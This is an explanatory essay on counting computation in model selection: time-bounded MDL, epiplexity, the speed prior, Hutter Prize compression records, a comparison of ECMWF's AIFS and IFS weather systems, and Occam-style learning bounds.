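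A forecaster may also need a longer model than the source because the forecaster has to reason backwards. A mystery writer can choose the murderer and then write the clues, but a reader has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues imitated this with a row of 32 cells that followed a chaotic rule for four steps. They hid some of the starting cells from a neural network and trained it to predict the result. With $h$ cells hidden, its log loss eventually approached $h$ bits, the lowest possible, but the amount of training required grew exponentially with $h$. The network appeared to consider every combination of hidden cells and rule out those that conflicted with what it had seen so far, which the source never had to do.

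### Measuring structure with neural networks

Since nobody can search through all programs for $P^*$, Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity with transformers, the type of neural network used in language models. The number of bits needed to store every weight can greatly overstate how much a network has learned, so they encoded the training process instead.

In the simpler of their two methods, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each piece of training data using the network's current predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both networks train on it, so they stay identical. Together, the encoded bits describe both the data and the final network. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network leaves an estimate for the network alone. For instance, if the log loss averages 0.1 bits per token above its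 final value over a billion tokens, the estimate is 100 million bits.

This method isn't rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which may not give an upper limit, and a program of the estimated length might not finish in time. In a stricter method, one network trains on samples from another, and the count includes only the bits needed to correct the first network's predictions towards the second's. The stricter method takes two to ten times as long. The simpler one typically gives figures several times higher, but the two rank datasets similarly.

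One experiment used rows of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The network was trained on a dataset of 100 million tokens to predict the row 48 steps after a random starting row. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, which the network soon learned to predict, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Rule 30 is chaotic, and the network made no progress on it, which gave the maximum entropy and no epiplexity. On rule 54, which mixes regular and irregular behaviour, the network kept improving and the epiplexity was high.

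The result for rule 30 reflects the type of network as well as the budget. Computing the row 48 steps ahead takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, or a few billion for the whole dataset if each cell is one token. Training even a small network of a million parameters on 100 million tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{14}$ operations. With that budget, a short program that applied the rule could predict every row perfectly, so the true epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are close to zero. Finzi and colleagues describe their estimates as upper bounds and proxies, and for rule 30 the estimate is very far from the true value. The experiment measured what a transformer learns in training, which can be much less than a forecaster could do with the same number of steps.

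They also ran an experiment on rule 54 in which some networks could find the short program. One design predicted the final row directly, while the other wrote out intermediate rows so it could learn to apply the rule repeatedly. With small budgets, the direct design gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step design suddenly did better, and both the total length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The Game of Life argument predicts this drop, because a forecaster with enough computing power to run the rule no longer needs the catalogue of patterns.

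Such drops are probably rare with natural data at realistic budgets. With a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters, Finzi and colleagues found the most epiplexity in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images. In every case, structure was only a small fraction of the total information. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, mainly the exact values of pixels. They suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it improves performance on such a wide range of other tasks.

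When each game in the chess data began with the final position and then listed the moves, the network had a higher log loss but learned more structure than when the moves came first. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen the position first was much better at judging which side was ahead. Two orderings of one dataset are weak evidence for a general link between epiplexity and performance on new tasks, and Finzi and colleagues say that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular task.

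### Finding a model within the budget

Time-bounded MDL, as defined above, selects the shortest qualifying program even if nobody could ever identify it. The estimates with neural networks are stricter because each program must train a network before making predictions. The budget therefore covers both training and use, but not the trial runs used to choose the best size and settings. Finzi and colleagues contrast this with V-entropy, an earlier measure that limits only the time needed to run a model and can therefore select one that would take unlimited data or computation to train.

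*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* reviews research on how hard it is to find short descriptions. One task is to decide whether any program of at most $s$ bits prints a string $x$ within $t$ steps, and another is to produce such a program. The survey reports that a method that only answers yes or no is often enough for learning, even though a learner has to produce something, such as a hypothesis or a forecast. This is because a method that can tell structured strings from random ones can be turned into a learning algorithm.

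Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Given the data $x$, we could forecast what comes next by comparing $K^t(xy)$ for each possible continuation $y$, and halving the odds of a continuation for each extra bit it requires. Without a time limit, this works because describing $x$, and then $y$ with the help of $x$, takes about as many bits as describing both together.

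With a time limit, the lengths may no longer add up to the same total in either order. It is easy to compute the product of two large primes, but recovering the primes from their product may be infeasible. Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy similarly depends on the order for any one-way function that rearranges the strings of a given length.

In the survey's definition of efficient prediction, an unknown program of at most $s$ bits, which may use random choices, runs for at most $t$ steps and prints a sequence of blocks. After seeing some of the blocks, the learner must generate the next one with nearly the right probabilities, and must succeed for most positions in most sequences. The survey then examines when estimates of $K^t$ are enough to do this efficiently.

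Pseudorandom generators set a limit on both tasks. The million-bit string in the earlier example has a $K^t$ of about 428 bits, but nearly every random string of that length has a $K^t$ close to a million. A quick method for estimating $K^t$ could therefore tell the generator's output from random strings. If secure generators exist, no such method works reliably, and no efficient learner can predict everything that a short, fast program might produce. Time-bounded MDL would then define a best model that we can't always find, even with a generous polynomial budget. The survey notes that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient solutions, so this limit doesn't rule out good predictions of text or weather.

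Limited memory can also make a simple rule hard to learn. One example is a rule that reports whether an odd number of 1s appear at certain hidden places in a string of $n$ bits. Specifying those places takes only $n$ bits. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Ran Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than $n^2$ needs exponentially many random examples to find the rule.

### The Hutter Prize

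The Hutter Prize applies a budget in practice. Marcus Hutter, who also worked on several of the theorems in the earlier sections, pays people to compress a billion-byte file from Wikipedia without losing anything. An entry's score is the size of its compression program plus the size of an archive that reproduces the file when run. The archive includes the decompressor because otherwise an entrant could put the whole file in the decompressor and submit an empty archive.

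Each program may use up to 10 gigabytes of memory and 100 gigabytes of disk space, but no graphics processors (GPUs). The time limit is 70,000 hours divided by the computer's score on a standard speed test, which comes to about 49 hours on one of the contest's test machines. A program earns no credit for running faster or using less memory than these limits require.

The score counts program size but not scratch memory, as long as the memory stays within the limit. An entry that uses a large neural network would lose if its weights had to be in the archive, but an entrant can include only the code that trains the network during decompression. The weights then count as scratch memory.

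Hutter explains the limits in the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. The same algorithm compresses better with more computation, and he wants to reward new ideas rather than expensive hardware. If 5,000 entrants each spent €100 on extra memory, their total spending would equal the prize fund of €500,000. He excludes GPUs mainly because they favour algorithms that perform many identical operations at once. He concedes that the exact figures are a matter of choice, but says that "some limit needs to be set".

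Without any limit, one could in principle approach the shortest description by running all possible programs in parallel. Hutter speculates that it might be a program of only a few kilobytes that simulates the universe from a simple beginning and then locates the file in it. He also considers replacing the time limit with Levin's penalty. A program that ran for 30 days would then score only 21 bits worse than one that ran for a second, while a winning entry has to save about a million bytes.

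The limits apply to compression as well as decompression, so they cover search time too. Compression can take much longer than decompression. In Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, which lists results for the same file, a program called Nakamichi took 95 days to compress the file and 1.3 seconds to restore it.

The Hutter Prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, lists a record of 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. The uncompressed file is about nine times as large. The compressor accounts for 441,463 bytes of the record and the archive for the rest (Bowery, 2024, *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*). A new record must be at least 1 per cent smaller. One may come soon, since Bowery (2026), in *Semi-automated Judging Assistant*, mentions a thirtyfold increase in the rate of entries.

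Mahoney's benchmark has no limits on time or hardware and leaves the compressor out of the score. In its March 2026 version, two programs ranked above the prize winner, at about 107.3 million and 108.2 million bytes. *tufazip* (He, 2026) then reached 105,388,353 bytes using a transformer with 163 million parameters that keeps learning as it compresses. The decompressor repeats the training, so most of the learned weights never have to be sent. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that a dozen programs combining several methods now beat tufazip. It also reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week each to compress and decompress, which the prize's rules don't allow.

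### Is the budget arbitrary?

Critics can object that someone has to choose the budget, and that the choice determines the winner. As an example, the table shows which program in Mahoney's March 2026 results has the smallest total size under each of several limits on decompression time. The timings come from different computers, so they are only a rough guide.

| Time allowed for decompression | Best program | Total size (million bytes) | Time taken |
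|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | zstd | 215.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | glza | 161.7 | 9.4 seconds |
| 5 minutes | mcm | 144.9 | 4.7 minutes |
| 1 hour | durilca | 127.8 | 30 minutes |
| No limit | nncp | 107.3 | 66 hours |

One reply is that a budget describes a forecaster's circumstances. A weather service that has to publish at six o'clock can't use a model that finishes at seven, and a service with a faster computer may reasonably choose a different model. Finzi and colleagues regard this dependence on the observer as essential to their theory. A rough budget is also often enough. In the three-program example, the quick rule wins for every budget from $2^{25}$ steps to just under $2^{50}$.

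Theorists usually avoid choosing a specific step limit by allowing any polynomial running time. This works for theorems about ever longer strings, but for a single string it rules out no program, because any finite number of steps is within some polynomial limit.

A forecaster who is unsure of their budget can average over several, for example by giving a budget of $2^i$ steps the weight $2^{-i}$. A program that takes $t$ steps fits every budget of at least $t$, and those budgets' weights sum to between $1/t$ and $2/t$. Multiplying by the usual weight for length gives the program a weight of roughly $2^{-|p|}/t$, as in the speed prior studied by Filan and colleagues. A logarithmic penalty on running time can therefore represent uncertainty about the computing budget. This doesn't require Schmidhuber's assumption that a machine with limited resources produces the world. Different weights for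 the budgets would give a different penalty.

The objection is harder to answer if the budget is supposed to determine what we believe. Suppose the forecaster with $2^{30}$ steps buys a computer that can run $2^{50}$. Their preferred model changes from the quick rule to the slow rule, and their forecast may change too, although they have no new observations. They have learned what the slow rule predicts, which is a good reason to change a forecast. But a colleague with a faster computer might have told them earlier that a rule of only 400 bits fitted all the data. Time-bounded MDL cannot use that information, because a model outside the budget has no influence on the forecast, however short it is.

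## The case for counting computation in use but not in belief

A forecaster who can run only $2^{30}$ steps could accept a colleague's report that a 400-bit rule fits all the data, conclude that this rule is probably right, and still use a quicker 900-bit rule for today's forecast. People who take this view think that two questions have been mixed up in the argument about running time. One is how probable a hypothesis is, which depends on the evidence and the hypothesis's description length. The other is which model to run, which depends on how valuable its forecasts are and on the time, memory and delay involved in producing them.

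### A formula for each question

For belief, we can keep the rule that counts length alone:

$$P(H \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-L(H)}\,P(D \mid H).$$

For use, we choose the program $q$ with the highest value of

$$V(q) = n\,\big[B(q) - c_t\,t(q) - c_m\,m(q) - c_d\,d(q)\big] - A(q).$$

Here $n$ is the number of forecasts we will need, and $B(q)$ is the expected benefit of acting on one of the program's forecasts. We calculate that benefit by averaging over the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, so the second formula uses the first. The program takes $t$ steps, fills $m$ cells of memory and delivers its forecast after a delay $d$, and each $c$ is a price. The last term, $A(q)$, is the one-off cost of finding, writing or training the program, including search time.

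A speed prior needs an exchange rate between steps and bits of program, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts. The formula for use instead converts steps and memory into money, at prices known to anyone who rents computers, or into whatever else the forecaster cares about.

Suppose versions of the slow and quick rules take new readings as input, so every forecast needs a fresh run, and the two always agree. Computing costs €0.05 an hour. A run of the slow rule takes 13 days and costs €15.64, while the quick rule costs less than a millionth of a euro per run. The quick rule needs only 32 kilobytes of scratch memory, so we can ignore the price of memory. We already have the slow rule, but would have to pay a programmer €2,000 to write the quick one. Dividing €2,000 by €15.64 gives 127.9, so the quick rule pays for itself at the 128th forecast, or much sooner if waiting is expensive.

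| Cost of one day's delay | Cost of each forecast from the slow rule | Forecasts needed before the quick rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15.64 | 128 |
| €10 | about €146 | 14 |
| €200 | about €2,622 | 1 |

It can even make sense to use a model that is almost certainly false. Suppose both rules fit all the old readings but sometimes disagree about new ones. The slow rule is then $2^{500}$ times as probable as the quick one. If they disagree in 5 per cent of cases and a wrong forecast costs €100, using the quick rule loses €5 per forecast on average but saves €15.64 of computing. Even if delay costs nothing, the quick rule pays for itself after 188 forecasts. If they disagreed in more than about 16 per cent of cases, the errors would cost more than the computing saved, and the quick rule would pay for itself only if delay was also expensive.

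### Theories that make the same predictions

It is odd to ask which of two programs is true when they always give the same output. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* uses the example of sorting a list of numbers. Bubblesort, quicksort and mergesort are different methods, and each can be written as many different programs, but all of these programs compute the same function. We can attach belief to the function and choose among the programs by running time and memory use. In the Solomonoff prior, the function's weight is the sum of its programs' weights, so adding the quick rule's $2^{-900}$ to the slow rule's $2^{-400}$ makes practically no difference to the total.

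Some people go further and treat Occam's razor itself as advice about which theory to use. They argue that if two theories always make the same predictions, we should prefer the simpler one because it makes predicting easier, but they don't claim that it is more likely to be true. Critics reply that this would mean ranking theories by running time, which often conflicts with ranking them by length.

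Matrix multiplication, an operation on square tables of numbers, illustrates the case for counting running time when choosing a method to use but not when deciding what to believe. The schoolbook method takes a few lines to state and uses eight multiplications for a pair of two-by-two tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a longer method that uses seven. We can apply either method repeatedly to larger tables by splitting them into quarters, so for tables with 1,024 rows the schoolbook method needs $8^{10}$ multiplications, about 1.07 billion, and Strassen's needs $7^{10}$, about 282 million. On small tables Strassen's method is slower because it uses more additions. Someone who believed whichever method ran faster would therefore have to change their mind about what matrix multiplication is as the tables grew.

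We can lengthen a fast program by adding instructions that it never reaches, so infinitely many long programs run just as fast. The fact that we can also lengthen any program by adding pauses therefore doesn't show that longer programs usually take longer, as one attempt to rescue the link between length and speed claims.

Two theories can agree about every observation but disagree about what exists. For example, one theory says that species evolved by natural selection, and another says that a god arranged the world to look exactly as if they had. People who count only length can call the second theory less probable because it adds a claim. Others say that no observation could settle a bet between the two, so only their shared predictions deserve a degree of belief. Both views are compatible with counting computation in use but not in belief, because neither requires a theory to lose probability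 for being slow to compute.

### Epicycles and easy learning

Scientists chose models for ease of calculation long before there were computers. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) discusses the historian Lucio Russo's account of Ptolemy's astronomy. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet travel round a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travelled round a larger one. Astronomers had known of Sun-centred models for centuries, but they calculated with ruler and compass, and combinations of circles were the most efficient method available with those tools. They could also fit the observations more closely by adding circles, much as engineers now add terms to a Fourier series.

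The psychologist Endress argues that ordinary learners also prefer what they can process easily, and that formal simplicity is a poor guide to how easily something is processed. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more readily than they notice that a figure consists of two identical shapes side by side, although producing the symmetrical figure requires an extra operation, reflection. Seven-month-old babies pick up the repetition in syllables such as "ledidi", but adults fail to learn the same pattern when it is made of nouns and verbs, as in noun-verb-verb. The pattern's formal complexity is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

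He also objects to the usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity, that changing the programming language alters it by at most a constant. The constant can be large enough to change which of two tasks is simpler. In a language with built-in addition and multiplication, the programs for adding and multiplying are equally long, but in a language with only addition, the program for multiplying is longer. He concludes that we can't use program length to predict what people will find easy unless we have a list of the operations built into the human mind. He also derives an implausible prediction from one MDL model of how infants find words in speech. Someone who hears "dog" repeated and then "pig" repeated, for one minute in all, should learn the words "dogdogdog" and "pigpigpig". After three minutes, each word should contain five repetitions.

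Endress gives good evidence that ease of processing affects what people learn. He is less convincing when he explains away experiments in which people seem to prefer simplicity. In one, participants were told about a space alien with two symptoms, and they overwhelmingly preferred one disease that explained both to two separate diseases. Endress suggests that a single cause may just be easier to hold in memory, but this experiment couldn't separate that explanation from a real preference for fewer causes.

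Some of his evidence also suggests that people don't keep belief and use separate. Readers judge a statement less true when the text is hard to read. Someone who defends the separation can call this a mistake, since legibility has nothing to do with truth, but anyone who chooses theories by ease of use is liable to make the same mistake.

### Weather forecasting

Weather services now make this choice several times a day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs two forecasting systems side by side. Its Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) simulates the physics of the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. Its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in operation since February 2025, is a neural network that predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. For longer forecasts, AIFS uses its own predictions as input.

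The network takes far less computation to run. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that a ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one GPU, and that training took about three days. A second version produces an ensemble of 51 slightly different forecasts at once to show the range of possible weather. According to ECMWF (2025), this version runs more than ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy.

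Part of that saving comes from a coarser grid. The ensemble version of AIFS has points about 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physics-based ensemble. As a rule of thumb, the computation needed for a physical simulation grows with the cube of its resolution, because a finer grid has more points in both horizontal directions and needs shorter time steps. A 31-kilometre simulation might need a fortieth of the computation of a 9-kilometre one, which would reduce the network's advantage from a factor of 1,000 to about 25.

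Training also uses energy. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found no published measurements of the energy needed to run any of the weather systems they compared, so they estimated it from running times and hardware. They estimated that GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, uses about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours for a five-day forecast and used about 2,900 for training. Spread over a year of four forecasts a day, training adds about 2 kilowatt-hours to each forecast, roughly 1,800 times the energy needed to run it. In the formula for use, $A(q)$ accounts for almost all of this energy.

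Even so, networks seem to save as much energy as their training used within a few forecasts. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) reports that training FourCastNet, an early weather network, used about as much energy as one ten-day physics-based forecast with 50 ensemble members. If a learned ensemble needs a thousandth of that energy to run, or even a twenty-fifth, it will have saved more than its training used by the second forecast. Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026), in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*, estimate that over a year learned models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based one, with training included. These estimates leave out some energy use, such as that of failed designs, and a weather service may run larger ensembles instead of using less energy.

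The system that needs less computation is often more accurate too. Moldovan and colleagues found that AIFS gained 12 to 24 hours over the physics-based IFS in the medium range, so its six-day forecast was about as good as a five-day or five-and-a-half-day IFS forecast. The current version, AIFS v2, began operating in May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues, in *Implementation of AIFS v2*, report errors in wave height about 10 per cent below those of the latest IFS.

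The single-forecast version is weaker on extremes. Its training penalises squared error, which pulls its forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. It forecasts too little heavy rain, and IFS scores better for falls above 10 millimetres a day. Two days before Storm Éowyn in January 2025, AIFS placed the strongest wind better, but slides from ECMWF show that it forecast a speed of 33 metres per second instead of 46.

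Ensembles can represent a range of outcomes instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based one and found that the learned ensembles were better at forecasting extreme heat on land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every lead time. Wessel and colleagues attribute many earlier contrary findings to comparisons between single forecasts that aimed at different quantities. The result is important because record-breaking heat is, by definition, outside the range of past observations at a given place, and one might expect a simulation based on physical laws to do best in such conditions.

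### What the weather network owes to physics

It is unclear whether the network is the more complicated of the two systems. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the saved ensemble network takes up 2.55 gigabytes, or about 20 billion bits, though that is an upper limit on how much it has learned. The basic equations of air flow fit on a page, but the code that solves them for a weather service is long. One upgrade to IFS revised its treatment of thunderstorms and cloud droplets and added a new model of the ocean and sea ice (ECMWF, 2026). Even if the physics code ran to five million lines of 40 characters, it would take up 200 megabytes, less than a tenth the size of the saved network.

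Forecasters believe that the atmosphere obeys the laws of motion and heat, and they use IFS and AIFS as imperfect tools for working out what follows. They don't have to believe either system in full as a hypothesis. IFS divides the air into boxes and approximates what happens inside them, and using AIFS doesn't commit forecasters to thinking that the atmosphere works like a neural network. But when the two systems disagree about next week's rain, AIFS's record of accuracy should affect what forecasters believe.

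AIFS also depends on physical simulation for its data. ECMWF trained it on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2022, made by combining observations with a physical simulation, and then on more recent estimates from IFS. Each new forecast starts from an IFS estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. When an upgrade to IFS changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS received, AIFS began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) calls these blobs "rain pox" in its slides.

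Another IFS upgrade in May 2026 would have raised AIFS v1's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20 per cent. ECMWF avoided most of this increase by training AIFS v2 partly on five months of trial data from the new IFS. In *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) still found temperature errors up to 30 per cent higher in parts of the Arctic, where the new IFS treats snow on sea ice differently. They measured those errors against IFS estimates, and the increase was less evident against observations.

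A count of the network's computation should therefore include a share of the physical model's. If ECMWF switched off IFS to save energy, AIFS would lose its starting conditions and new training data. This may change, since the University of Toronto's *AI used to 'democratize' how we predict the weather* describes a network that goes straight from instrument readings to a forecast. For now, the comparison is between using the physical model for everything and using it mainly to supply the network with data.

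### When nobody can run the preferred hypothesis

Separating belief from use is easy when we can find out what the more probable hypothesis predicts. Suppose instead that the slow rule needed $2^{90}$ steps. At a billion steps a second, one run would take 39 billion years. We couldn't check whether the rule fits the data, so we couldn't calculate $P(D \mid H)$. We also couldn't find out how often the quick rule agrees with it, so we couldn't calculate $B(q)$ either.

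It is also unclear what belief means here. A forecaster who claims to believe the slow rule but always bets by the quick rule behaves exactly like someone who believes the quick rule. If we judge beliefs by bets, the limit on computation has determined this forecaster's beliefs too.

Defenders can answer that we may be uncertain about the result of a calculation, just as we are about the weather. Suppose we have run the original slow rule, with its $2^{50}$ steps, on 200 sets of readings, and the quick rule agreed with it on 190 of them. We would then bet on the quick rule's next forecast at odds of about 19 to 1, while someone who was sure of the quick rule would accept far worse odds. If we can never run a hypothesis, we can test its shortcut against observations instead, as weather forecasters do every day. If the hypothesis is true, the observations show what a full run would have predicted,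 apart from chance.

This answer requires an account of how to assign probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations. Ordinary probability theory doesn't provide one, because it gives a statement's logical consequences at least as much probability as the statement itself. Someone certain of the slow rule and its input would therefore have to be certain of the output before calculating it. We also have to judge from experience which shortcuts to trust, and we can test only those we have enough time and memory to run. Computation would then affect our forecasts but not the probability of the underlying law.

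A hypothesis that takes too much computation to run in full may also have consequences that are easy to work out. Earlier versions of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convection than rain in total. Moldovan and colleagues prevented both errors by building limits into the network's final layer. When they retrained the network without the limit on total rainfall, its rain forecasts were about as good as the previous version's, so nearly all the improvement had come from that limit. The forecasters' beliefs about rain had improved their tool without anyone running a longer simulation.

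We can also use beliefs about the underlying laws to anticipate when a tool may stop working. Colfescu and colleagues note that climate projections have to cover conditions outside the observational record, and that progress with learned models has been slower there than in weather forecasting. A forecaster who considered only how accurate a model had been and how much computation it used would have less reason to expect trouble than one who also believed the physics.

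None of this helps if a hypothesis takes too much computation to run, has no consequences that we can work out with little computation, and has no known relation to any model that we can run. We could still call it probable if somebody else had checked it against the data, but our forecast would be the same as if we had excluded it for exceeding a limit on computation.

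## What the mathematical guarantees require

A proof that shorter rules predict better would give us a reason to trust a short rule even if it is impractical to run. Learning theorists have proved several results that appear to show this, and some present them as support for Occam's razor. The proofs are short, so we can check where they use length and what happens if we also penalize running time.

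### A limit on the error of short rules

The best-known result, from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), concerns how often a rule that fits past data could be wrong on new data. Suppose we have $m$ emails correctly labelled as spam or ordinary mail, drawn independently from one source, and we find a rule that labels all of them correctly. Its error rate is the probability that it mislabels the next email from that source.

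A rule with an error rate of at least $\varepsilon$ labels all $m$ emails correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. For 10,000 emails and an error rate of 3 per cent, this bound is $e^{-300}$, so any particular bad rule is almost certain to mislabel at least one email. But we chose from a vast number of rules, and one of the bad ones may have labelled every email correctly by chance.

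To allow for this, we give each rule $h$ a codeword of $|h|$ bits in a prefix-free code before seeing the emails. We also choose $\delta$, the chance of failure that we will accept, and give each rule its own threshold:

$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

A rule whose error rate exceeds its threshold fits all the emails with probability at most $e^{-\varepsilon_h m} = \delta\,2^{-|h|}$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one such rule fits is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. By the Kraft inequality, that sum is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule that fits all the emails has an error rate no higher than its threshold.

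Suppose two spam filters have the same sizes, running times and memory needs as the slow and quick rules from the earlier example, and both fit all 10,000 emails. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is about 2.8 per cent for the 400-bit filter and 6.3 per cent for the 900-bit one. These are upper limits on the error rates, so the longer filter may still make no mistakes. Both limits hold at once, so the filters disagree about at most 9.1 per cent of future emails. The theorem does not show which filter is right when they disagree.

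A similar result covers rules that make some mistakes on the examples. The true error rate then exceeds the observed one by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|h|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which is 11.8 percentage points for 400 bits and 17.7 for 900. A learner who minimises the observed error plus this margin trades fit against length, much as in MDL.

Blumer and colleagues limited computation only by limiting search time. For some kinds of rule, nobody knows a fast way to find the shortest one that fits the examples, so they required only a fast method that finds a fairly short one. If the true rule has $\ell$ bits, the learner may return a rule of up to $\ell^c m^\alpha$ bits, where $m$ is the number of examples, $c$ is at least 1 and $\alpha$ is less than 1. With $c = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, a learner given 100 million examples of a 400-bit rule may return a rule of four million bits, and that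 rule's error rate is still at most about 2.8 per cent. The formula doesn't include the returned rule's running time, although a learner that tests the rule on the examples has to run it.

A longer form of a rule can also be easier to find. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) discuss rules made of a few lists of conditions, such as "an email is spam if it meets every condition on at least one of these three lists". Finding three lists that fit the examples is as hard as colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match, another problem without a known fast method. But we can rewrite any three-list rule as a set of requirements, each met by any one of three conditions, and it is easy to find a set of such requirements that fits the examples. The rewritten rule can be much longer, since three lists of ten conditions become 1,000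 requirements.

### Any weights fixed in advance will do

The proof uses length only once, to ensure that the numbers $2^{-|h|}$ add up to no more than one. Any other weights $w(h)$ with that property would do as well, if we choose them before seeing the data:

$$\varepsilon_h = \frac{\ln(1/w(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

In a 2025 draft, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg discusses a more general theorem that allows the same freedom. He quotes the textbook writers Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who conclude there is "no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses". A rule gets a better guarantee when we give it more weight, whatever our reason.

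We may therefore divide each weight by the rule's running time, as Levin complexity suggests. A filter may take longer on some emails than on others, so we should use its longest running time on any permitted email. Otherwise the weight would depend on the sample. The table gives the ceilings for several penalties, with 10,000 emails and $\delta = 0.05$.

| What we count | Slow filter | Quick filter |
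|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Length and $\log_2$ of running time | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Length and $\log_2$ of scratch memory | 2.9% | 6.4% |
| Length and one bit per memory cell | 31% | none |
| Length and one bit per step | none | none |
| Length, with a budget of $2^{30}$ steps | none | 6.3% |

"None" means the formula gives more than 100 per cent or the filter has no weight. A logarithmic penalty of 50 bits for running time raises the slow filter's ceiling by only about a third of a percentage point. The theorem holds with any of these penalties and without them, so we can't use it to decide whether to count running time.

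Adding a penalty doesn't lower any ceiling in the table, because we took weight from rules without giving it to others. If we had chosen the quick filter before seeing any emails and given it half the total weight, its ceiling would have been 0.04 per cent. If we choose a single filter and then test it on 10,000 new emails, we can give it all the weight. A perfect score then gives a ceiling of 0.03 per cent, whatever the filter's length or running time.

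Excluding slow rules improves the guarantee only by reducing the number of rules. Suppose we give equal weight to all $2^{400}$ possible 400-bit rules. A time limit that excluded half of them would let us double the weight of each remaining rule, which would lower the ceiling by 0.007 percentage points. To halve the ceiling, the limit would have to exclude all but about one rule in $2^{200}$.

Running time can't replace length altogether, however. The weights can total at most 1, but infinitely many programs have the same running time. If weight depended only on running time, they would all have the same weight and the total would be infinite. At most 1,000 rules can have a weight of a thousandth or more, so we need a way to single out a small number of rules. Length does this because there are few short codewords. We can add a penalty for time or memory, but the proof doesn't require one.

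### Comparing total log loss

The Occam bound assumes that the examples are independent. There is a similar guarantee for log loss that holds for every sequence. Suppose we combine many predictors into one by averaging the probabilities they give to whole sequences, using weights $w(i)$ that add up to at most one. The average is at least $w(i)$ times the probability given by predictor $i$. As Sterkenburg shows, taking logarithms gives

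$$\text{loss of the mixture} - \text{loss of predictor } i \;\le\; -\log_2 w(i).$$

The log-loss guarantee for the Solomonoff prior is an example of this, and here too the proof works for any positive weights.

The speed prior $S_{Kt}$, which Filan and colleagues studied, is the same sum over programs as the Solomonoff prior $M$, but with each program's weight divided by its running time $t(p,x)$. Every running time is at least one step, so the division can't increase any term. $M(x)$ is therefore at least $S_{Kt}(x)$ for every string $x$, and the total log loss of $M$ is never greater. But $S_{Kt}(x)$ is also at least $2^{-|p|}/t(p,x)$ for every program $p$ that prints $x$. The time penalty therefore adds at most $\log_2 t(p,x)$ bits to the bound on loss relative to any one program, or about 40 bits for a trillion steps.

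How much this matters depends on how the running time grows with the number of observations, $n$.

| Steps needed to print $n$ bits | Extra loss, $n = 1{,}000$ | Extra loss, $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | at most 20 bits | at most 40 bits |
| $2^{\sqrt n}$ | at most 32 bits | at most 1,000 bits |
| $2^n$ | at most 1,000 bits | at most 1,000,000 bits |

If each new bit doubles the running time, the guarantee is no better than the loss from guessing every bit with a fair coin.

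Comparing the two sums like this is unfair to the speed prior, because neither is a full probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then nothing more, so $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ can add up to less than $M(x)$. The shortfall is larger for the speed prior, since every further bit takes more steps. Before forecasting with either one, we would scale the values for 0 and 1 to add up to one. Scaling can only reduce the loss, and it may cancel most of the time penalty. If one program has nearly all the remaining weight, the scaled forecasts will nearly match that program's, however small the weight has become.

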